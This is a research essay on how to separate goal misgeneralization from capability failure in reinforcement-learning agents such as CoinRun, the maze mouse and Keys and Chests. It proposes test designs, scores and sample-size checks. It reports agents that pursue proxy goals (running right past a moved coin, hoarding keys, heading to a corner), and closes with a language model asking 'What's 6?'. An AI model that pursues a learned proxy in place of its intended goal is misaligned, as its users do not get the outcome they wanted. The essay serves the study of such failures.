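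Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't justify rejecting the odder rows of the table as contrived. They measured the complexity of each planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Every pair has to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last three rows take the policy and add a few lines of code, which puts them close to the minimum. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also leaves the policy unchanged and hardly affects the length, so simplicity can't establish whether the mouse likes or hates the corner. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any pair short.

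They also conjecture that the correct account of a human being is far more complex than the degenerate ones, because human biases are numerous and specific. This applies less well to a mouse in a maze, because "take the shortest route to the corner" is a short description. Even so, that description could be at most slightly simpler than the degenerate ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they presumably share many of these assumptions.

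### Evidence from outside the behaviour

The idea of scoring skill and goal separately predates the coin experiments. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) suggested treating an agent's robustness in new situations as two quantities, one for capabilities and one for alignment, but conceded that there was no obvious way to measure either. In the discussion under it, one participant brought up Armstrong and Mindermann's result, and another asked why anyone would split robustness in two if a policy can't be split into a planner and a reward. The reply was that the result only rules out splitting observed behaviour without further assumptions, and that we usually have further information. For example, experiments with fine-tuning or prompting often let us guess which kind of failure occurred.

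This is a good reply because the theorem is about policies, while fine-tuning acts on the network that produces the policy. Two networks could choose the same move in every maze and still respond differently to training, and the quick-tuning definition of capability relies on this difference. Prompting would not help here because the coin and maze agents take only pixels as input.

Fine-tuning resolves only part of the ambiguity. The mouse that wants the corner and the mouse that assumes the cheese is there might both learn to fetch displaced cheese after a little practice. We would then know that the mouse could already find its way around, but not whether practice had changed its goal or corrected its assumption.

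Knowing how an agent was built can help distinguish a wrong goal from a failed skill. The same discussion gives, as a clear case of failed capability, the example of a robot that searches for the plan that scores highest on a reward function its designers wrote. In an unfamiliar setting, the search may be too hard and the robot does badly, but its goal is still known because the reward function is in the code. Someone who ignored the code, assumed the robot planned perfectly and inferred a reward function from its movements would get a different one, and would mistake the failure for a wrong goal. The code can't settle the question for the networks in the coin and maze experiments, because they have no written goal.

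Some definitions of capability depend on the goal inferred from an agent's behaviour. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, calls an agent capability robust if it performs well on its behavioural objective even off-distribution. The behavioural objective is the reward that "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" would infer from the agent's behaviour. One objection, raised in a discussion of Hubinger (2020), is that it is far from clear what the perfect version would be. If the inference may return "1 point for each move the mouse actually makes", as in the maze table, every agent is capability robust, including one that runs in circles. The definition can therefore distinguish robust agents from others only if we restrict the goals that the inference can return.

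### Comparing agents with devices

Langosco and colleagues took their formal test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018). The test compares how well a goal (the "agent" explanation) and a fixed reaction rule (the "device" explanation) predict a system's moves. Langosco and colleagues restrict the goals in their version.

For a path τ, the two explanations have the probabilities

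p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

where R runs over possible goals, d runs over possible reaction rules, and η is the weight that each goal or rule has before anyone sees the path. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

In Langosco and colleagues' grid, each possible goal is to reach a particular square. An agent makes a best move towards its square with probability 1 − ε and some other move otherwise. The calculation averages over all values of ε, so it doesn't assume a particular error rate. A device's only input is the kind of square it is facing. These choices are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. They exclude the goal of making exactly the moves the agent makes, as well as agents that are mistaken about where their target is.

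The results were as follows. A smaller −log p means a better prediction.

| Type of path | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | P(agent given τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The researchers ran the test on paths they had scripted on a 20 × 20 grid, not on paths from a trained network. They used shortest paths for goal misgeneralization and mainly 50-step random walks for capability failure. The test appears to separate the two failures almost perfectly, but this only required distinguishing a shortest path from something close to a random walk, which is easy to do by eye.

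The figures for capability failure confirm this. A sequence of 50 random choices among four directions has −log p = 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3. The device explanation scored 69, so it predicted the path no better than guessing, and the agent explanation did slightly worse. The odds against an agent are only about 14 to 1, whereas the odds in favour of an agent for the goal misgeneralization path are about 8 million to 1. So the low probability of an agent doesn't mean the test found a reaction rule behind the failure. Orseau and colleagues got much the same result from a random walk of 100 steps, with scores of 141.64 for the device and 144.11 for the agent, and a probability of 0.08 for the agent.

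The scripts also omit the difficult case, in which an agent walks purposefully to the wrong place because it lacks some skill. The mouse that assumes the cheese is in the corner would take the same path that the researchers scripted for goal misgeneralization, so it would also score 0.9999.

The test classifies a path rather than the policy that produced it. A policy that has memorized a single route takes the shortest path from its usual starting square, so the test would classify it as an agent there and as a device from almost any other square. When the policy starts from its usual square, the test can't distinguish a memorized route from a general ability to navigate.

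#### Skilled devices and agents that change their minds

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a wider range of behaviour. They moved a triangle by hand around a small grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. In one run the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the test still favoured an agent over a device, so even inefficient pursuit of a goal can count as the behaviour of an agent. Running in circles and turning at every wall both counted as the behaviour of a device.

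The wall-following result shows that skill and goal-directedness are different. A mouse that always keeps one paw on the wall will eventually find the cheese in any maze without loops, and the training mazes have no loops. This mouse would have a high success rate, but a simple reaction rule explains everything it does.

The triangle also headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. An agent explanation that allowed for rare changes of goal scored 30.30, much better than the device explanation's 64.49 (lower is better). Without that allowance, the agent explanation scored 92.14, so the test would have classified the triangle as a device. Langosco and colleagues did not allow for changes of goal in their grid. In Keys and Chests, the agent collects one key after another and sometimes opens a chest, so the same version of the test could well classify it as a device. By the formal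 definition, its hoarding would then not be goal misgeneralization, although it is one of the paper's four examples. Adding "collect keys" to the list of goals would probably fix this, but only because a person had already watched the agent and decided what its goal was.

CoinRun could be a borderline case. Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat, for which "keep the temperature near the setting" and "if it is too cold, start heating" are about equally simple descriptions. For the CoinRun agent, "it wants to get to the right" and "it presses right and jumps at obstacles" are similarly close, so the result may depend on which reaction rules we allow. If we allowed any computer program, a device could contain its own planner, and Orseau and colleagues note that this limits the advantage of the agent explanation. They suggest penalizing programs that take a long time to run.

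Langosco and colleagues didn't calculate these probabilities for their trained agents. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

### Later measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid assuming that a goal-directed agent is good at reaching its goal. They start from a known utility function, such as 1 point for reaching the corner. For each average score a policy could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then find which of these policies best predicts the agent's actions, and the agent's goal-directedness depends on how accurate those predictions are.

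This method suits the coin and maze experiments because the researchers already have two candidate goals to compare. They would need to compute the reference policies, which is feasible in a small maze but much harder in CoinRun. They would also need to report how high the best-fitting policy scores, because a goal and its opposite always get the same value. This is because the most random policy that averages u on some utility function is also the most random policy that averages −u on its negative. Suppose a mouse at a junction can go only to the corner or to the cheese, and picks the corner 90% of the time. A mouse that wants the corner and succeeds 90% of the time would behave the same way as one that wants the cheese and succeeds 10% of the time. Mazes with many other places to go would help, since a mouse that merely avoided cheese would have no reason to prefer the corner.

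*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) instead models how planning goes wrong. It treats the agent's current plan as a separate hidden variable that depends on its goal, its situation and its previous plan, so a wrong turn can come from a poor plan for the right goal. Applying this to the mouse would require a realistic model of its mistakes, and a network without memory can't carry a plan from one step to the next, as this model assumes.

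*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) looks at a policy's internals as well as its behaviour, so its approach would need the weights of the trained networks. Xu and Rivera point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. They also mention the related idea that goal-directed systems should adapt well to out-of-distribution settings. A measure built on this idea would need tests that change the layouts or dynamics, because an agent that ignores the coin doesn't have to adapt when the coin is moved.

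Whichever goal we attribute to the agent, we may want to predict what it would do on untested kinds of level. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on an agent's behaviour in new environments from its past behaviour alone. The derivation assumes that the agent is guided by a world model, an internal picture of how the environment works. Applying the bounds to CoinRun would first require showing that its agent has such a model, since a network that has only learned when to jump may not.

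Researchers have also begun to score language model agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's moves with an optimal route to a goal chosen in advance.

### Keys on the screen and a mouse in the corner

One participant in the *2-D Robustness* discussion asked whether there is any capability failure that isn't also a goal failure. Another gave the example of an image classifier fooled by an altered picture. The first asked why this shouldn't count as a goal failure, if the goal is to classify pandas accurately. If we can describe goals freely enough, we can call almost any mistake either a goal failure or a capability failure. This problem came up in practice in two incidents in the maze games.

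In Keys and Chests, the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues describe it as distracted. We could call this a failure of goal, because the agent pursued things that looked like keys. But if capability means understanding the dynamics, it is also a failure of capability, because an agent that understood them would not try to walk to a part of the screen that no path reaches. The behaviour didn't serve the proxy goal of collecting keys either, since the agent collected none. The agent looks competent only if we describe its goal as getting close to anything that resembles a key.

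Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studies a similar fault in agents that plan by imagining states to aim for. Some of the imagined states are impossible to reach, but most such agents treat them as reachable. Zhao adds an evaluator that estimates whether a target is feasible, so the agent can reject infeasible ones, and reports that this significantly improved the performance of various kinds of planning agent. A badly trained evaluator can also misjudge feasibility, and according to *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024), more training doesn't simply fix this.

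The key-hoarding agent doesn't plan this way, but the ability to reject impossible targets might help it too. If it could tell that the pictures were out of reach, it might open the last chest. That one change would improve its understanding of the world and also change what it pursues. Ngo and colleagues expect a better model of the world to make an agent with a biased reward model pursue the wrong outcomes more competently. This suggests testing whether an agent misses the target more or less often after its understanding improves. The key-hoarding case limits this test, because better understanding can also remove a mistaken target.

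The agent in the line-and-gem maze occasionally got stuck in a corner, which sounds like a failure of skill. When a mouse trained with its cheese in the corner ends up in a corner, we call it a wrong goal. Watching either agent for longer wouldn't help much, because a goal of being in the corner and a habit of pushing against walls both predict that it will stay. Training history is reasonable evidence for the different labels, but it isn't part of the behaviour. Reaching the corner earned the cheese mouse a reward in every training maze, whereas the other agent was trained to reach a yellow line that could be anywhere.

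The distinction also affects how to interpret the reported result. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 mazes, but Langosco and colleagues don't say in how many of the other 11 or so it went to the red line and in how many it got stuck. Going to the line would show that it sometimes preferred shape to colour, while getting stuck would be no evidence about its preference.

### Counting the steps to retrain

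In a comment on Mikulik's post, a reader called William_S proposed a way to measure an agent's skill in a new setting, whatever its goal.

1. Use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from the agent's behaviour in the new setting.
2. Train a new system until it does as well on that reward function as the original agent.
3. Count the training steps that the new system needed.

Suppose the inferred reward for the cheese mouse is "reach the corner", and a new network needs 30 million steps to match the mouse's performance. For a mouse that runs in circles, the inferred reward might be for circling, which a new network could learn in 10,000 steps. We could tell from the small number of steps that the circling mouse lacks skill, without deciding what it was supposed to do. William_S wanted a measure of competence that relies less on human judgement. This one would also be practical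 for agents of this size, since each full training run by Langosco and colleagues took roughly 30 hours on one graphics processor.

The first step brings back the ambiguity between planner and reward. If the inferred reward gives a point for each move the mouse makes, the new network gets feedback at every step, and the count measures how hard the mouse is to imitate. An erratic mouse could then appear more skilled than a competent one. William_S suggested that the new system might instead learn by imitation from the start, but it would then be less clear when it had become as competent as the original. The count also depends on the network, the training algorithm and how often the reward arrives, so it is mainly useful for comparing agents under the same set-up, as William_S intended.

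Unlike quick tuning, which continues training the existing agent towards the intended goal, the measure trains a new system, so it doesn't count skills that the agent has but doesn't use. A mouse that could fetch cheese anywhere but always goes to the corner would score only for reaching the corner.

After a target-only shift, the new network would practise on mazes from the usual generator. A count of 30 million steps would then measure how hard ordinary mazes are to learn, and the mouse had already learned those in training. To measure out-of-distribution capability, researchers would have to count steps on levels with changed layouts, dynamics or visuals, and they would need a second count for comparison. Suppose the CoinRun agent completes 20% of levels with a weaker jump, and a new network matches this after 1 million steps. If a new network needs 50 million steps to complete nearly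 all of these levels, the agent has kept only a little of the skill they require. If it needs 2 million, the levels are easy to learn, and the low first count is much weaker evidence that the agent has kept so little.

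## Test designs that would separate the two failures

Researchers could separate a wrong goal from a failed skill by varying the target's location and the conditions for the skill independently. In CoinRun, they could put the coin at the right-hand end or at a random spot. They could also leave the chasms unchanged or make them slightly wider than any the generator produces, but still narrow enough to jump. Combining these choices gives four kinds of test level.

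| | Ordinary chasms | Wider chasms |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end | Baseline | Capability control |
| Coin at a random spot | Target-only shift | Combined shift |

Baseline levels are ordinary held-out levels, and an agent's success on them is S(p). Langosco and colleagues used only the left-hand column of this table.

In the capability control, the coin stays at the end of the level while the chasms get wider. An agent that pursues the coin and an agent that only runs right have to do the same thing to finish a level, so if either completes fewer levels than before, a wrong goal can't be the cause. S(p′) is the success rate in this control.

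A definition from Abdel Sadek and colleagues makes the requirement for a control precise. They call a level θ non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal R̃ is also best for the true goal R:

argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ).

Here V is a policy's expected total reward on the level, with later rewards counting slightly less. The paper uses the definition to describe training levels that never discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy. A level with this property is also suitable for testing skill alone, however strange its layout.

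The combined shift shows whether the agent's preference holds on unfamiliar levels. An agent might seek coins on ordinary levels but run right on unfamiliar ones, and neither single shift would reveal this.

### Scores for skill and goal

Let E be the share of episodes in which the agent reaches either the coin or the end of the level. The competence score for a kind of level compares this share with the baseline:

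K = E / E_baseline.

The goal score considers only the episodes that count towards E. Let t be the share of these in which the agent gets the coin, and let b be the same share when the agent can't see the coin. Then

G = (t − b) / (1 − b).

A score of 0 means the agent gets the coin no more often than it would by accident, and 1 means it gets the coin in every run where it reaches either the coin or the end of the level. An agent that avoids coins has a negative score. When the coin is at the end, t and b are both 1 and the formula gives 0/0, so G applies only to levels with a moved coin.

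Researchers can measure b with the same agent, as Shah and colleagues did in their invisible-coin test, by recording whether its path runs through the coin's position. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent would have a goal score of about 0.08, and their retrained agent about 0.36, when compared with a policy that ran right and jumped at random. These values are approximate because they include episodes in which the agent died.

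Correcting for accidents also multiplies sampling error by 1/(1 − b). If the coin lies on the agent's usual path nine times out of ten, an error of 0.01 in t becomes an error of 0.1 in G. Researchers could place coins further from the usual path, but an agent pursuing them would then have to turn back or climb to a ledge, which may make it die more often.

### An example with three agents

The numbers in this example are invented. Three agents each play 1,000 levels of each kind. The steady runner and the fragile runner both ignore coins and run right, but only the steady runner copes with wider chasms. The coin seeker goes after coins and also copes with wider chasms. On baseline levels, each agent gets the coin 950 times.

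| Agent | Capability control: coin | Target-only shift: coin / end / neither | Combined shift: coin / end / neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady runner | 900 | 390 / 570 / 40 | 380 / 540 / 80 |
| Fragile runner | 300 | 390 / 570 / 40 | 260 / 180 / 560 |
| Coin seeker | 890 | 920 / 20 / 60 | 850 / 30 / 120 |

When the coin is moved, the runners reach it by accident. Out of 1,000 ordinary levels, each runner would reach the end of 950 if no coin stopped it. The coin is on its path in 380 of those levels, and comes before its fatal mistake in 10 of the other 50. With wider chasms, the fragile runner would reach the end of 300 levels. The coin is on its path in 120 of those, and comes before its fatal mistake in 140 of the other 700.

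To calculate the scores, suppose the coin seeker would behave like the steady runner if it couldn't see the coin.

| Agent | K, target-only shift | G, target-only shift | K, capability control | K, combined shift | G, combined shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady runner | 1.01 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Fragile runner | 1.01 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Coin seeker | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

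The two runners score the same under the target-only shift because they play ordinary levels in exactly the same way. Someone who saw only these results would conclude that both agents' capabilities generalized and their goals did not. The capability control distinguishes them, because one runner completes 900 levels and the other completes 300.

The fragile runner is capable enough to meet the definition of goal misgeneralization in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* if the only new distribution is the target-only shift, but not if the new distributions include the combined shift. Researchers who claim goal misgeneralization therefore need to list the shifts on which they tested the agent's skill.

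The fragile runner's results also show why b must be measured on the same kind of level as t. Because the runner often dies before the end of a level, coins it hits by accident early on make up a larger share of its successes. That share rises from 41% under the target-only shift to 59% under the combined shift, although the runner does not pursue coins. If researchers reused the accidental rate from ordinary levels, its goal score would be 0.31 instead of 0, and they would conclude that wider chasms had made it start pursuing coins. The same accidents raise its competence score from 0.32 in the capability control to 0.46 in the combined shift, so the control measures skill better.

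In the combined shift, 560 of the fragile runner's episodes end before it reaches anything, which leaves little evidence about its goal. Researchers could recover some of that evidence by intervening to keep the episode going. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar method for agents that follow written instructions through a visual scene. The method searches a failed run for errors, replaces the agent's output at one of them with a correct output, and lets the run continue. If the corrected run succeeds, that error counts as a cause of the failure. When several errors qualify, the method attributes the failure to the earliest.

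In CoinRun, a scripted player could take over for one jump whenever the agent was about to fall, then hand back control. If the agent then passed the coin and carried on to the end of the level, this would be evidence of a wrong goal as well as a failed skill. The number of rescues per level would also measure skill more finely than whether the agent finishes the level. The scripted jump should change as little as possible, since landing next to the coin could make an agent that was only running to the end look as if it were seeking the coin.

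Even with rescues, the two scores aren't completely independent. Zhao argues that judging a possible target requires capability to generalize, because the agent has to understand whether and how it can reach the target. For example, a coin seeker might wrongly judge that it can't jump the wide chasm between it and the coin, and take another route to the end. Its goal score would then fall because it misjudged how far it can jump. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing levels where the coin is on the near side of the widest chasm with levels where it is on the far side.

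### Comparison agents and further training

The fragile runner might complete only 300 levels of the capability control because those levels are very hard. To find out, researchers could train a specialist from scratch on levels with wider chasms and the coin at the end. If the specialist completes 930 of them, the fragile runner lacks a skill that this kind of network can learn. If the specialist completes only 330, the fragile runner's low score shows little about its skill.

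A lower reference point matters too, because a policy with no visual input can still complete about half of ordinary CoinRun levels. Suppose it completes 150 of the levels with wider chasms. We can score this policy 0 and the specialist 1, using the same kind of scaling that Shah and colleagues applied to their agents' affinity for trees. The fragile runner then scores (300 − 150) / (930 − 150), or 0.19, and the steady runner scores 0.96.

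Another useful comparison is an agent with the same network design, trained on ordinary layouts with coins at random spots. Its success rate shows how often such a network can reach moved coins after being trained to do so. If this agent also misses many coins in the combined shift, the other agents' misses there are weaker evidence of a wrong goal.

Researchers should test chasms of gradually increasing width, because a single width can be so easy that every agent passes or so hard that every agent fails. The results would form a curve showing how competence falls as chasms get wider. Shah and colleagues varied the target in a similar way, moving the start of the range of coin positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, in both training and testing.

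The competence score for a runner measures only its skill at running right. To find out whether it could also fetch coins, researchers could continue its training on ordinary levels with moved coins and the true reward, and measure its goal score after 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million steps. They could train a new network for the same number of steps as a comparison, which Armstrong and colleagues' experiment lacked. They could then test the retrained runner on the combined shift. Since its extra training contained no wide chasms, success there would show that its skill at fetching coins carries over to unfamiliar layouts.

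The fragile runner fails two-thirds of the levels in the capability control, but it would still count as capable by Shah and colleagues' quick-tuning definition if a little further training were enough for it to clear wider chasms. For an agent that has to work in new conditions immediately, its performance without that training matters more.

### What a sample of 102 episodes can show

In the maze experiment with a line and a gem, Langosco and colleagues reported that the agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 episodes. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p in n episodes is

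[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For p = 0.89 and n = 102, this gives a range of about 81% to 94%. The sample is large enough to show that the agent usually went for the gem, but the true rate could be anywhere in that range.

This sample size is less adequate for the competence score, which depends on the difference in success rates between two kinds of level. With 102 levels of each kind and rates near 90%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 9 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 85%, researchers would need about 680 levels of each kind.

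Additional training runs matter more than additional episodes, because two networks trained in the same way from different random seeds can generalize differently. In the follow-up to the line-and-gem maze, for example, a new seed could change which colour channel an agent used to detect its target. Training runs take more compute, though, since a trained agent can play thousands of levels without further training.

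Suppose five networks complete 95%, 93%, 90%, 92% and 60% of the levels in a capability control, with 1,000 levels for each network. The average is 86%. Treating the results as 5,000 independent episodes gives a margin of error of 1 point, while treating the five networks as the sample gives 18 points. The wider margin is the right one for a claim about this way of training agents, because the narrower one describes only these five networks.

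Shah and colleagues' CoinRun experiment would be a reasonable model for the design. They trained ten agents for each condition and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. Their Monster Gridworld experiment would be a less suitable model because they discarded the best and worst training runs. Discarding the best and worst of the five networks would raise the average to 92% and hide the one that lost much of its skill.

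### When the control also separates target and proxy

A capability control works only if the target and the proxy call for the same behaviour, and researchers don't know in advance exactly which proxy the agent has learned. Suppose they mirror the CoinRun levels, so that the agent starts on the right and the coin is at the left-hand end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the far end" still call for the same behaviour, but "move right" doesn't. An agent that had learned to move right would do so, as it did in training, and push against the right-hand wall. It would score 0 for competence, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that its skills had failed to generalize, when it had actually learned the wrong goal.

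A combined shift could also happen by accident if someone used mazes from two studies. Langosco and colleagues trained their mouse with the cheese in the upper right corner, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues put it in the upper left. Their walls also follow different rules. If someone tested one group's mouse in the other group's mazes as a control for layout, they would change the cheese's corner as well as the walls.

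Longer levels are a safer test for Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, which see only their surroundings and have no memory to count steps. Shah and colleagues' agents have memory, so they could have learned to keep running for about the usual time. In longer levels, that proxy would no longer lead them to the coin. Longer levels also leave agents less time to spare before the episode ends, so researchers should extend the time limit.

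One way to detect such a problem is to run the agent trained with randomly placed coins on the same control. If only the agent trained with the coin at the end fails on the mirrored levels, those levels have probably separated the coin from its proxy. The check isn't conclusive, because the agent trained with randomly placed coins had to look for them and may have had more practice at moving left.

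Some levels may also have become impossible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that about 18% of their mazes with the cheese in the corner had no route to it, compared with about 7% when the cheese was at a random spot, because a couple of walls are enough to cut off a corner. Even a mouse that navigated perfectly would therefore succeed more often when the cheese moved from the corner to a random spot. Their program calculates the shortest path in every maze, so researchers could use it to remove the impossible levels. But when walls are dense, the remaining mazes tend to have short routes, so it would be fairer to compare mazes whose shortest routes are the same length.

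### What recent experiments vary

Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closest to using the two scores, in a study of how to prevent goal misgeneralization. They built three grid games. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and touching the dish ends the episode even if the cheese is elsewhere. The third is a version of Keys and Chests. In all three, the training and test generators place walls independently with a probability of 25%. Switching from ordinary to distinguishing levels changes the cheese's position in the first game, separates the cheese from the dish in the second, and replaces 3 keys and 10 chests with 10 keys and 3 chests in the third.

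One study compared two ways of choosing training levels. In domain randomization, the standard method, a fixed generator supplies the levels. The alternative aims for minimax regret, which means making the agent's maximum regret as small as possible. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent earns on a level and the most that any policy could earn there. An adversary, a program that selects training levels, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high. If the agent is a mouse that ignores cheese away from the corner, its regret is high on levels with cheese elsewhere, so it soon gets more practice on them.

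With domain randomization, the mouse kept going to the corner until around 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods worked with 1% of such levels, and some worked with fewer. The most powerful version could calculate the true regret and edit levels as well as select them. It stayed robust in all three games even when only 1 training level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the proxy.

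The researchers took two further measurements to check that low reward came from a wrong goal. The agents earned high reward on ordinary levels, except for Keys and Chests agents trained only on the opposite mix of objects. On distinguishing levels, the agents that missed the true goal still scored well on the proxy, which the researchers never rewarded in training. The first measurement corresponds to the baseline, and the second to competence under the target-only shift. There was no capability control, because the walls followed the same rule throughout.

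Checking ordinary levels was still worthwhile. In another experiment, the adversary chose the levels where the agent earned the least reward, even if no higher reward was possible. For most training mixtures in the corner game, around 80% of the levels it collected were impossible, and the agents learned to do very little. They scored badly on distinguishing levels, which on its own could look like a wrong goal, but they also scored badly on ordinary levels, so they lacked skill.

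The adversary may also have improved the agents' skill in unfamiliar mazes. The version that edits mazes adds and removes walls and moves the mouse's starting position, so its training mazes needn't resemble those from the usual generator. The researchers note that earlier work promoted such methods for improving capability generalization. Because their own test mazes came from the usual generator, a better score could reflect a better goal, but it wouldn't show how well any new skill carried over to other kinds of mazes.

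The minimax regret theorem doesn't distinguish the two failures either. If a policy's regret is at most ε on every level in a set, its average regret is at most ε on any mixture of those levels, so it can't lose much reward either by heading for the corner or by getting lost. For the mouse, the set contains every arrangement of walls on the grid, so the guarantee covers unfamiliar layouts as well as moved cheese. It doesn't cover changes outside the set, such as a slippery floor. The trained agents also only approximate the ideal policy.

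To make the study's heat maps, the researchers kept the walls and the mouse's starting position fixed, tried the cheese in 122 positions, and coloured each square by the reward the agent earned with the cheese there. Some agents had blind spots, where they failed to get the cheese. Each map describes one of eight trained networks, so the exact location of its blind spots may be due to chance. Researchers could make a similar map of skill by keeping the cheese in the corner and either varying the mouse's starting position or adding a wall at each square in turn.

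The study's mazes would suit the four-part design well because a single number, the probability that a square is a wall, controls how dense the walls are. At the training value of 25%, with the cheese in the corner, the other 168 squares have 42 walls on average, with a standard deviation of 5.6. Raising the probability to 30% increases the average by about 1.5 standard deviations, so the mouse would have seen many mazes with that many walls. At 35% the average is 3 standard deviations above the training average, and at 40% it is 4.5. Testing at all these densities would therefore cover a range from wall counts the mouse saw in training to ones it almost never saw.

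It would also take little compute. One training run with domain randomization took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor. Training ten mice with the cheese in the corner, ten with the cheese anywhere and ten specialists in dense mazes would take about 20 hours in total. Training thirty CoinRun agents would take about 900 hours at the speed Langosco and colleagues reported for an older processor.

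The dish game can give agents different goals without changing their mazes. Each agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, one for each kind of object, and the researchers repeated the dish's grid six times to make it more prominent. With only one dish grid, even domain randomization was fairly robust when distinguishing levels were rare. By varying the number of dish grids, researchers could train some agents to follow the dish and others the cheese, with nearly the same experience of walls, and then compare how both groups cope with denser mazes.

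Brown and Young also recorded almost all the data needed to compute the scores. For each pair of objects, they ran an agent through 100 mazes and counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. If one object is the target and the other the proxy, the share of episodes in which the agent reached neither is 1 − E. Their agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

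These experiments changed the objects, some of which had colours or shapes that the agents had never seen, but kept the usual 8 × 8 mazes. When an agent reaches neither of two unfamiliar objects, it may have failed to navigate the maze or may not have been pursuing either object. Placing its familiar goal object in a set of unfamiliar mazes would help to distinguish these explanations.

A case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) changes the layout and the target at the same time. The agent trains on one grid, with its goal always in the top right corner and lava always in the same place. The test levels place the goal at random and move the lava. If the agent fails on one of these levels, we can't tell from the score whether it was heading for the old corner or didn't know how to get round the lava. The researchers could inspect the agent directly because its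 policy is a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no tests. For an ordinary neural network, they would need levels that change only the lava.

### Varying what training kept fixed

Shah and colleagues point out that they deliberately designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. They propose varying "fixed" features, meaning those that stayed the same throughout training, at test time and estimating what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization. Their example is an AI scheduler trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when a user called Alice usually met her friends in restaurants. The scheduler might learn to book restaurants instead of arranging meetings where Alice prefers. The fixed features in this case include the absence of a pandemic, the absence of a major world war, and the availability of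 cheap clean water in developed countries.

The proposal would be more informative if researchers also counted the features that lead to capability misgeneralization. For example, they could make a short list of these features for CoinRun with the coin always at the end.

| Fixed feature | Coin and proxy after the change | Failure that the change could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the coin | Apart | Wrong goal |
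| Strength of the jump | Together | Failed skill |
| Artwork of platforms and saws | Together | Failed skill |
| Colour of the coin | Together | Probably neither, since a runner reaches the coin anyway |
| Side on which the agent starts | Depends on the proxy | Either, and the score alone can't show which |

Only one of these five changes clearly tests the goal. If only that change produced goal misgeneralization, the estimate would be 20%, but a list with more ways of moving the coin would give a higher figure. To avoid influencing the estimate through their choice of changes, researchers could change every constant in the level generator's code according to a rule fixed in advance. They would also have to decide whether to change features together. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, and some failures may appear only when two features change at once.

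Counting features also avoids having to measure the size of each change, for which there is no common scale. Moving the coin from the end to the middle and widening a chasm by one square are both new to the agent, but we can't say which change is bigger. Statistical distance doesn't help, because if the training levels never contain a moved coin or a wide chasm, the total variation distance between training and test levels is at its maximum of 1 for both changes. Researchers also can't use the amount of retraining each change requires, since that depends on how well the agent's goal and skill generalized, which is what they are trying to compare.

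The four-part design can therefore show that an agent clears chasms one square wider than any in training but ignores a coin in the middle of the level. This result can't establish that skills are generally more robust than goals, because a different chasm width or coin position could reverse the comparison.

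## Measuring skill separately from goal in language models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is about general-purpose AI, but its example of goal misgeneralization is the game agent that ignored a relocated coin. With a language model, unlike such an agent, researchers can ask for one part of a task separately and read the working the model writes before it answers. But they seldom know what the model saw in training, so they can't easily tell which tasks are new to it.

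### A model that asks what 6 is

In 2022, Shah and colleagues included Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, among their examples. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for both values before answering. They used these dialogues in place of training and did not adjust the model's parameters.

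The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. With one or three unknowns, the model asked for the values it needed. With none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering.

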